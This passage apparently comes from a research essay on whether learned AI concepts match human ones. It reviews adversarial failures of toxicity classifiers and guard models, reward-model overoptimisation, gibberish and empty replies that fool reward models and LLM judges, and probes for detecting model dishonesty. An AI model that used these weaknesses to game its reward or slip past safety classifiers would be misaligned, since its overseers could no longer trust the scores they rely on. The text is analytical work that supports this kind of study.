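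You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because a nearest-neighbour measure is local and does not depend on exact distances. They built a measure that is global but also does not depend on exact distances. For each network, they connected all the items in a tree with the shortest possible total line length, then counted the lines that two networks' trees shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with the networks' capacity, so convergence is not confined to close neighbours.

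To bring distances back in, You and colleagues gave each shared line or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_X - \log \tilde{D}_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{D}_X$ and $\tilde{D}_Y$ are the two distances, each scaled to its own network, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. As $\tau$ decreased, agreement weakened and the trend with capacity flattened. But the test becomes severe very quickly. When two distances differ by 5 per cent, the weight is 0.95 at the tolerant setting ($\tau = 1$) and less than 0.01 at the moderate one ($\tau = 0.01$), so networks could agree fairly well about distances and still fail the test.

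Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that even agreement about neighbours dropped substantially when the networks had millions of items to choose from instead of about a thousand. With so many candidates, a vision model given a photograph of a car finds another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption finds the same model of car in any pose. The networks agree mostly on the coarse grouping, in which cars are near other cars. That grouping is the part that matters for the argument about adversarial examples, because calling a car an ostrich is a coarse mistake.

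Some critics accept the measurements but reject the appeal to Plato. *Reality and Practice* (2026) points out that the mathematics compares only relations between items, and that the end point it identifies is a statistic of which things occur together in the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, a worry that the shuffling test partly answers. A simpler reason for caution is that all these networks learned from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote. They could be converging on human habits of recording the world, which would be convenient for alignment but would be little evidence of what a learner with other data would do.

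### Same neighbours, different boundaries

Two networks can agree perfectly on these measures and still have different concepts. Suppose the outline in every photograph of a pet is cat-like to a degree $u$, from −1 for an obvious dog to 1 for an obvious cat, and each photograph also contains an invisible checkerboard of strength $0.01u$. Network A represents a picture by measuring $u$ from the outline, while Network B measures the strength of the checkerboard and multiplies it by 100. Both classify the picture as a cat if the result is above zero.

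The two networks compute the same number for every ordinary photograph. The distances between photographs are therefore the same in both, and any measure of similarity gives them a perfect score. If an attacker adds a checkerboard of strength −0.02 to a clear picture of a cat, the change is well within the usual limit of about 0.03. Network A still computes 1 because the outline has not changed. Network B computes −1 and classifies the picture as a dog, because the checkerboard's strength has fallen from 0.01 to −0.01. Network A's decision boundary depends only on outlines and network B's only on checkerboards, so the two boundaries coincide only for the combinations that occur in real photographs.

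Real networks mix many cues, so they rarely differ this cleanly. But the studies of convergence scored networks on captioned pictures and videos that nobody had altered to fool them, and those scores cannot distinguish network A from network B. They support the claim that networks agree on ordinary inputs, which people who argue from adversarial examples already accept. Computing the same scores on altered pictures would be a much more relevant test.

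This also limits what we can expect from the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its defenders point out that a concept can have a precise centre and spread without a sharp edge, so nobody needs to settle whether a log counts as a tree. This is a reasonable account of borderline cases, but it doesn't cover a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, which no person would find borderline.

### Whether human-like networks are harder to fool

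Comparing networks with people and animals, instead of with one another, gives a more direct test. If human-like representations brought human-like boundaries with them, the networks that most resemble biological vision should be the hardest to fool. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) checked this for 144 vision models, using 105 measures from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests. Some measures compare a network's activity with recordings from the visual cortex, and some compare its answers with people's. Others, which Brain-Score classes as engineering tests, record accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures. Hoak and colleagues averaged the scores of each kind and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average could explain at three L-infinity budgets.

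| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human answers | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships was statistically significant at the largest budget, which is still only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. An earlier version of the study, with 118 models, found somewhat stronger links of up to 13, 7 and 27 per cent.

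Individual tests correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. The networks that were harder to fool processed texture more like the early visual cortex, and they preferred shape when shape and texture conflicted. Networks that could still recognise an object after its overall structure had been destroyed tended to be easier to fool. With 105 tests, some will correlate with robustness by chance, but these results share a theme that fits the earlier experiments on shape and texture.

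Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex, because the standard attacks did not run properly on them. Those networks had been a leading example of brain-like design making a network more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the original tests overestimated their robustness.

Current measures of how closely models resemble people are therefore a poor guide to robustness, and the measures themselves may be partly at fault. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) generated artificial answers from one known model, then fitted many candidate models to those answers. The model that had generated the answers predicted them best less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of simulated trials, so such a flexible fitting procedure can make the wrong network look the most human.

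### Senses, aims and culture

The most common objection to the hypothesis is that concepts depend on the system that uses them. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that two systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike. Harwood imagines a 6-by-6 board of black and white pixels and two programs that can flip them. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. The programs see the same board and have the same limited memory, but the first would learn "top half" and "bottom half", while the second would learn "rim" and "middle". With unlimited memory, a program might learn no categories and just store the right action for each of the 36 pixels. Harwood suspects that little of the hypothesis will remain once its defenders require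 systems to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and aims.

Wentworth replied that learners need similar surroundings but not similar senses or aims. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He accepted that if learners with different aims failed to converge, this would be strong evidence against his view, provided they had developed fairly general abilities. In his view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and a weak or specialised learner uses only some of them. This is closer to Maxwell's limited set than to one compulsory scheme. A learner could avoid natural abstractions only by being wrong or by using enormously more computation or data.

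The reply is coherent, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test for now. A classifier or a Go program that diverges from people may not be general enough to count as a counterexample. Language models are much more general, but they learned from human writing, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that other learners would agree too.

Another commenter replied that if Harwood's two programs played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict what would happen next. An AI system that works among people likewise has a reason to learn the concepts they act on, whatever its own aims are.

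Differences between cultures also pose a problem for the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts, because human minds are far more alike than a human mind and a machine. For example, Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow. Defenders answer that both groups may have chosen from the same limited set of concepts according to their tools and needs. Wentworth adds that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. This answer works well for snow and stars but is less convincing for values, where Wentworth himself has doubts.

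Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection starts from those doubts. Commenting on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he wrote that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expected less overlap with human concepts tied to action, and least with what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. One example is "easy to understand", since a machine may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He also counts human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, as reflective concepts. One reader replied that anything that predicts people must model their internals, so it should represent their values fairly explicitly, though it would have no particular reason to adopt them.

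Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts, and thinks near-certain disaster would be a reasonable forecast if so. Yudkowsky suspects that they disagree more about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI system at a chosen concept, even one it already represents well. He doubts that these methods can, and Wentworth shares that doubt.

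## Tests of toxicity and harmful-content classifiers

Step 5 of the argument predicts that a learned concept of harm will differ from the human one, as learned object categories do. Programs that detect abusive language are the most direct test, because developers train them on human judgements of harm and researchers have recorded the programs' mistakes since at least 2017.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. It handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services. Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end after 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced.

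### From ratings to a verdict

To build Perspective, its developers collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Developers then have to turn several ratings into one label. If $k$ of $n$ raters call a comment toxic, the simplest rule labels it toxic when $k/n$ is more than a half. This rule gives the same label to a comment that six of ten raters called toxic and one that all ten did. Developers can instead train the model to predict the fraction $k/n$. Training then works as it does for images. The model gives each new comment a score, and the website's operators choose the score at which to hide a comment or send it to a moderator.

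Guard models do a similar job for chatbots. They are usually language models further trained to judge whether a request or an answer is unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers 14 hazard categories. Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is hateful, without training it specially for the task.

These classifiers can do very well on ordinary inputs. *RSafe* (2025) cites internal English tests in which Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of harmless texts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.939 out of 1.

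### One insult in four versions

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and converts the total $s$ into a toxicity score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The total starts at −1. The word "idiots" adds 3, "cruel" adds 0.5, and "not" subtracts 0.3. Every other word, including any the classifier does not recognise, adds nothing.

| Sentence | A person's verdict | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
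| People from Northtown are idiots. | Toxic | 0.88 |
| People from Northtown are idoits. | Toxic | 0.27 |
| People from Northtown are not idiots. | Harmless | 0.85 |
| It is cruel to say "people from Northtown are idiots". | Harmless | 0.92 |

The classifier labels only the first of the four sentences correctly. It gives its highest score to the sentence that objects to the insult.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on nine abusive phrases from the service's own demonstration page. Their average toxicity score was 85 per cent, which fell to 14 per cent after small changes to the spelling of the offensive words. When the researchers instead negated the original phrases, so that most of them no longer insulted anyone, the average was still 76 per cent. The researchers had tried different respellings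 until the score dropped, and they found Perspective fairly tolerant of random misspellings.

All of these are failures, but they have different causes, and some of the causes have little to do with the concept of harm.

### Text the model cannot read

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven published hate-speech detectors and automatically altered hateful test sentences in six ways that left them readable to people. The alterations changed spelling or word spacing, or added unrelated harmless words.

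Five of the detectors used a fixed vocabulary and replaced every other word with the same "unknown" marker, so a respelled insult gave them no information. For each of the five, at least one alteration cut the F1 score on hateful sentences to 0.01 or less. The other two detectors read short sequences of characters, which often stay intact when a word is respelled. Their scores started at 0.75 and never fell below 0.47. Training on altered sentences restored most of the lost performance for most of the alterations.

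By then Perspective had improved too. Gröndahl and colleagues gave it the respelled phrases from the year before, and their average toxicity score was 72 per cent, up from 14. But a new combination of changes brought all nine phrases below 40 per cent, the level below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

Such failures are weak evidence that machine and human concepts differ, because someone who doesn't know a slang spelling will also miss the insult without having a different concept of an insult. Deliberate respelling matters to anyone running a website, but it seems to cause few mistakes on ordinary material. When Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of hateful texts that commercial services had missed, spelling accounted for at most 3 per cent of the causes they recorded for any service.

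Unfamiliar languages can cause the same problem on a larger scale. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested models on hateful sentences in languages spoken in Southeast Asia. On indirect insults in Tamil, Google's Gemini was right 93 per cent of the time, OpenAI's o3 79 per cent and DeepSeek 29 per cent. A low score may be due more to a model's weak Tamil than to a poor understanding of hatred.

### Reliance on particular words

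A classifier that recognises every word can still give some of them too much weight. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, who worked at Jigsaw, found that early toxicity models gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In their test set, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the same rate held in training, Bayes' rule gives

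$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} \approx \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

More than half of the comments containing the word were toxic, compared with about one in ten comments overall. Training therefore rewards a model for relying on the word, just as it rewards relying on non-robust features in photographs. Unlike those features, this pattern is visible to people, who know that the word is not what makes a comment toxic.

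Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data. They then measured how often a model scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. This rate rose from 95.2 to 96.0 per cent on artificial sentences about different groups and stayed almost the same on ordinary comments. The small gain came from correcting a known imbalance in the data and did not require a better definition of toxicity.

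Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a systematic test of hate speech detectors. They interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research to find out where detectors were likely to fail. They then wrote 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and 11 contain harmless ones that closely resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The full set has 3,728 sentences.

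Perspective correctly classified 89.5 per cent of the hateful sentences but only 48.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, was 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It recognised just 3.8 per cent of negated hateful statements as harmless, and 15.6 per cent of sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Two detectors built on BERT, an early language model, also failed most of these cases.

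A detector with that record has learned something closer to "contains hostile words about a group" than to "attacks a group". The argument predicts this kind of concept divergence, and ordinary tests had not revealed its extent. The divergence was also slow to disappear. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective's handling of negated insults had not significantly improved since the 2017 tests, although the 2018 results show that its handling of spelling had. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran *HateCheck* on three openly available language models with various definitions of hate speech. On average, Llama-3 misclassified 94 per cent of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, Flan-T5 85 per cent and Mistral 77 per cent.

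Current models do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four general-purpose models in September 2026 and found balanced accuracies of 95.3 to 96.6 per cent on *HateCheck*. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still had noticeable trouble with quotations, though it misclassified only 27 of 173. In its stated reasons, it identified the text as a quotation but still treated the quoted words as objectionable.

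This is the best evidence for Christiano's side of the 2018 exchange, at least for text. Models trained on large amounts of human writing have mostly stopped confusing hostile words with hostility, without anyone having to list every exception. However, *HateCheck* has been public for years, so the models may have seen its sentences in training. It is also a fixed test set that nobody optimised against these models, and image networks with similar scores on ordinary photographs can have a robust accuracy of zero.

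Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded chatbot answers and checked whether six open guard models changed their verdicts. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, presumably because of the word "unsafe". Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that a model had confidently called safe had at least one rewording that flipped the verdict, compared with 24 to 83 per cent of those it had been uncertain about. The rate was 36 to 75 per cent for answers it had confidently called unsafe, but round figures such as 50 and 75 suggest that there were few of these.

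A small language model both wrote the rewordings and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some of the flips may have been justified. The researchers then trained the guard models to give all versions of an answer the same score, which made scores about 58 per cent less variable. The improvement only partly carried over to styles missing from the training, such as legal jargon or pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3, the flip rate among confidently safe answers in those styles rose from 6.5 to 10.0 per cent after the training, although it fell in the other two groups. Defences in image recognition and Go also work best against the kinds of attack used to develop them.

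Classifiers that rely on hostile words also miss harm expressed without them. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw in 2024. The services missed between 2 and 28 per cent of hateful comments in a collection of mostly open abuse, but between 33 and 75 per cent in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful sentences with few slurs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, gives the example of a ToxiGen sentence proposing to keep disabled children out of public schools, which two of three general-purpose models flagged.

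On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items and ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, missed 50.2 per cent. These results are much worse than the score of 0.939 on internal tests. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since ShieldGemma covers only four categories of harm and a benchmark may include others.

### Missing context

Whether a sentence is offensive can depend on who says it and to whom, and a classifier given only the text lacks this information. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary or friendly. Perspective gave two harmless phrases in the dialect toxicity scores of 90 and 95 per cent, while their equivalents in general American English scored 6 and 7 per cent.

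The researchers also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled. Among tweets the workers considered inoffensive, it flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0 per cent of those in the English more typical of white users. Overall accuracy hid this problem. It was higher on the tweets in African American English, at 94.3 against 87.5 per cent, probably because workers had labelled most of them offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly everything in the dialect usually agrees with the workers.

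The labels were partly at fault. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate, from 0 to 1, whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them which dialect each tweet was in. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when workers weren't told the dialect and 0.44 when they were. The classifier had fairly accurately learned a judgement that people revise when they have more context.

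Slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use raise the same problem. In the tests by Wang and Song, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs. A person who saw only the sentence, and not who wrote it, might make the same mistake.

These errors silence the people that moderation is supposed to protect. They are weak evidence that machine concepts are alien, because much of the fault lies in what the raters and the classifier could see. They do show that the label on a text can change when the labeller learns who wrote it. This problem is easy to miss in the image experiments, because learning who took a photograph of a cat rarely changes its label.

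### A different boundary for harm

The strongest evidence that machine concepts differ from human concepts would come from a model that processes the sentence correctly, has the context it needs, and still separates harmful from harmless content differently than people would.

Some of these differences are only differences of definition. Gröndahl and colleagues found that detectors with F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.86 on their own collections scored between 0.11 and 0.51 on collections made by other researchers. When they retrained the detectors on another collection, all the designs did about equally well on it. One collection covered personal attacks, another racism and sexism, and a third hostility to refugees and Muslims, so people had taught the detectors different categories. Perspective also raised its score for "You are great" from 3 to 82 per cent when the researchers added a swear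 word. That is a mistake if the classifier is meant to detect hate speech, but less clearly one if it is meant to detect language that some people find rude.

The four models tested in 2026 also share a boundary for hate speech that differs from *HateCheck*'s. All four misclassified the same 26 *HateCheck* sentences, when about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse aimed at individuals or at groups without legal protection, such as "You are human garbage". *HateCheck* labels these non-hateful because its definition requires an attack on a protected group. But Wang and Song asked the models about "hate speech" without giving that definition, and many people would use the term as broadly as the models did.

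Another of their results, which is harder to explain away, comes from 421 sentence patterns in *HateCheck* in which only the group changes. The researchers compared each model's verdicts on the same sentence about seven groups. Hy4 Preview, a Chinese model, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. In one pattern, the speaker says they can't stand "women like you". Hy4 called this personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. Its stated reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 patterns where it missed the sentence about women and caught it for other groups.

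Unusual spelling, missing context and hostile vocabulary cannot explain the gap, because they stay the same within a pattern. A vague question cannot fully explain it either. When the researchers added a definition that lists sex among the protected characteristics, the gaps narrowed only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The same definition does not mention immigrants, and Hy4 began to miss more hateful sentences about them, on the grounds that they were not on the list. That literal reading is arguably defensible, but ignoring sex, which is on the list, is a clearer failure.

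The gap already existed in 2020, when one of the BERT detectors was right about 35 per cent of the pattern sentences concerning women and 69 to 74 per cent of those concerning every other group. It is smaller in current models but remains. The models may have learned it from people, who have long treated hostility to women as a private matter. The trained annotators who checked *HateCheck* did not distinguish hostility to women from hostility to other groups, but they were working from its definition. Nobody has given the same paired sentences to untrained people, so it is uncertain whether the models differ from the public or resemble it too closely. The models' stated reasons may also not be what produced their verdicts, and it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone whether a model internally represents a sentence as hateful but fails to report it.

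### How far people agree with one another

We can claim that a classifier's concept differs from the human concept only if people share one. People largely agree on what counts as a cat or a car, but they agree much less on what counts as offensive language.

Researchers often measure it with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

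Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they answered at random with the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the dialect study, two workers agreed 76 per cent of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. They would have agreed about 54 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.48. Kappa was 0.30 for whether the tweet offended them personally.

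When raters disagree this much, a classifier's errors don't necessarily show that its concept of toxicity differs from human ones. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, its majority label is "toxic." A program that perfectly copied one of those raters, chosen at random, would have a three in ten chance of being marked wrong, even though it was using a human concept.

The same difficulty arose in the audit of commercial services. Two of its researchers read about 2,000 texts that the services had supposedly misjudged and recorded the cause of each error. For missed hate, they rejected the original label or said they were unsure in 19 to 30 per cent of their entries, depending on the service. For false alarms, the range was 11 to 24 per cent. "Unsure" included some cases where they accepted the label but could not explain the error. Even so, a substantial share of the failures counted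 in such tests is open to dispute. The two researchers also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.61.

Röttger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out disputed cases. They wrote no tests of hateful humour, for example, because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. Five trained annotators then checked every sentence, with a kappa of 0.93, and the researchers removed the few sentences on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. A model that fails on *HateCheck* therefore fails by a standard that people share, which makes the test's results the firmest in this field. However, the test covers only the undisputed part of the concept, so a model could score 100 per cent and still judge the disputed cases in a way that no group of people would accept.

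Some developers now build the disagreement into the model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard model with three verdicts, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", so that websites with different standards can treat the middle group differently. This represents disagreement more accurately than a majority vote, but someone still has to decide what counts as controversial. A third verdict also would not have helped with the dialect tweets, where raters who lacked the context could agree on the wrong answer.

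## Tests of reward models and of internal signs of honesty and harm

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2018 about the concept of approval, and developers now train reward models to learn roughly that concept. While a moderation classifier mostly processes text that people wrote for one another, a reward model scores the answers of a learner that keeps changing them until the score goes up. The search in step 6 of the argument is therefore part of a reward model's normal use.

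### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually collect human preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The reward model, normally a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

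$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero and no upper limit. The comparisons also don't determine how the model should score text that nobody would offer as an answer, because people never compared such text.

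Developers can use the finished reward model to choose the highest-scoring answer from many samples, or to train the answering model with reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of continuing this search for a long time. They used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of human judges to pick the better answer in each comparison, and trained other reward models, the proxies, on those choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold-standard model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

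For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve of the gold score as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before the optimisation. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, if the formula still holds that far out.

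Larger answering models did better overall, but their gold scores peaked at a similar distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues also tried a common precaution, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but this did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. They varied the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they derived no explicit law for its effect.

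The 2024 paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard for judging answers and found the same curve in methods that train the answering model directly on human comparisons. The decline therefore also occurs in systems without a separate scoring network.

This evidence is cleaner than the image experiments in one respect, because the gold standard defines the right answer and nobody has to assume what people would say. But the gold standard is itself a network, so the curves show one network diverging from another that it was trained to imitate. They do not show what the imitating network got wrong, or whether people would have noticed.

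### When only the wording or format changes

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, looked for specific errors in ten leading reward models. They started from RewardBench, a standard test on which leading models pick the better of two answers at least 95 per cent of the time, and altered its questions and answers in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and renamed variables in computer code. For most changes, they altered both answers in the same way and checked only whether the model still preferred the same one, because a change such as wrapping an answer in quotation marks arguably makes it worse.

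The clearest result comes from the mathematics test. In the original version, the better answer always gives its result in a box and the worse one always gives it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. A model that judged by format alone would have dropped to nearly zero, so this one was mostly responding to something else, presumably the mathematics. Still, a change in layout that people would ignore altered its verdict in more than a fifth of cases.

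Some of the other changes test reading more than judgement. For example, one set of prompts was written in a simple letter-substitution code, and a model that cannot decode a question may still be able to recognize a good answer to it in plain English. The researchers designed every change by hand, without searching for the weaknesses of any particular model, and they expect that changes found by such a search would do more damage.

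They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the usual way.

| Part of the test | Usual training, original | Usual training, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
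| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

As with robust image networks, the extra stability came with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. On altered inputs, the penalty helped everywhere except on the safety questions, which its training data did not specifically cover. It also helped against changes other than paraphrase, which lowered accuracy in ordinary chat by 8.3 points instead of 15.9. Most defences of image networks have generalised less well than this, though nobody had optimised the changes tested here to cause errors.

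### High scores for answers without content

Reward models also tend to favour long and flattering answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wordy, step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem that reached the wrong answer but scored higher than 99.8 per cent of the responses. Such errors do not clearly show that a reward model's concepts differ from human ones, because people are also impressed by length and apparent effort, and the model may have accurately learned its raters' preferences.

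That explanation cannot account for the results of Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test. They trained a language model only to raise the reward model's score, without requiring its output to be language. They ran two versions of the attack on 100 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt, and compared the scores with those of answers written by GPT-5.

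| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random strings | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 100% |

By the preference formula, a 26-point lead means people would choose the gibberish in all but about four of every trillion comparisons. Random strings scored badly, so being unfamiliar is not enough to score well, and the attacker had to find particular patterns. The result closely resembles the finding that television static could fool image networks.

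Ordinary training is less likely to produce such text, because it starts from a model that writes normal sentences and usually penalises large departures from them. Zhang and colleagues left that penalty out. However, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a model trained to solve mathematics problems, with a language model judging its answers. After 167 training steps in one run, the model produced gibberish, and the judge approved it after citing a number that was not in it. From step 169 the model gave empty answers, which the judge also approved.

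Over ten such runs, a judge hardened against known tricks reduced the average number of wrongly approved answers from 655 to 42. In the run the paper describes in detail, the judge's remaining errors were approvals of coherent but mistaken mathematics, which a hurried person might also accept.

General-purpense language models make similar mistakes when developers use them as judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges given the correct solution still accepted replies that contained no solution. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports false approval rates as high as 80 to 90 per cent, and the affected models included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4. Those models are well behind today's, but even then size did not reliably solve the problem, and medium-sized judges sometimes balanced accuracy and robustness better than larger ones. Training judges on examples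 of empty replies reliably helped, whereas asking them to reason first did not.

An older paper, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), describes a program that achieved a win rate of 86.5 per cent on a popular automatic test by giving the same irrelevant reply to every question. Its designers built the reply to interfere with the judging procedure, so the result is better evidence about that procedure than about the judge's concept of a good answer.

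### True statements and honest speakers

Honesty depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true, so nobody can grade it from the words alone. Someone who mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest when they say so, and dishonest if they say "Canberra" to mislead a visitor, even though that answer is correct. With language models, researchers can look for the belief inside the network.

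They usually do so with a linear probe. They feed the model statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its internal activity $h$ at the end of each statement in one layer. They then fit a list of weights $w$, leaving the language model itself unchanged:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activity over the training statements, and $w$ is the "truth direction". The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher value than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

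The labels record facts about the world, so this procedure produces a probe for truth. The probe can test honesty only if it tracks what the model represents as true, even when the model's answer differs.

### Whether truth probes carry over

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over to new topics and sentence structures. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an earlier team's probes failed when "not" was added to the kind of statement they had been trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that truth directions depend heavily on the layer.

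In a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1, probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements, so they called nearly every true one false. A probe would behave like this if it measured how well the words go together. It would rate both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, because "Paris" and "France" go together. In the middle layers, the probes handled negated statements well but did much worse on statements that required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

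*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead attributes the negation failures more to the choice of language model than to the probe. But its test counted any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

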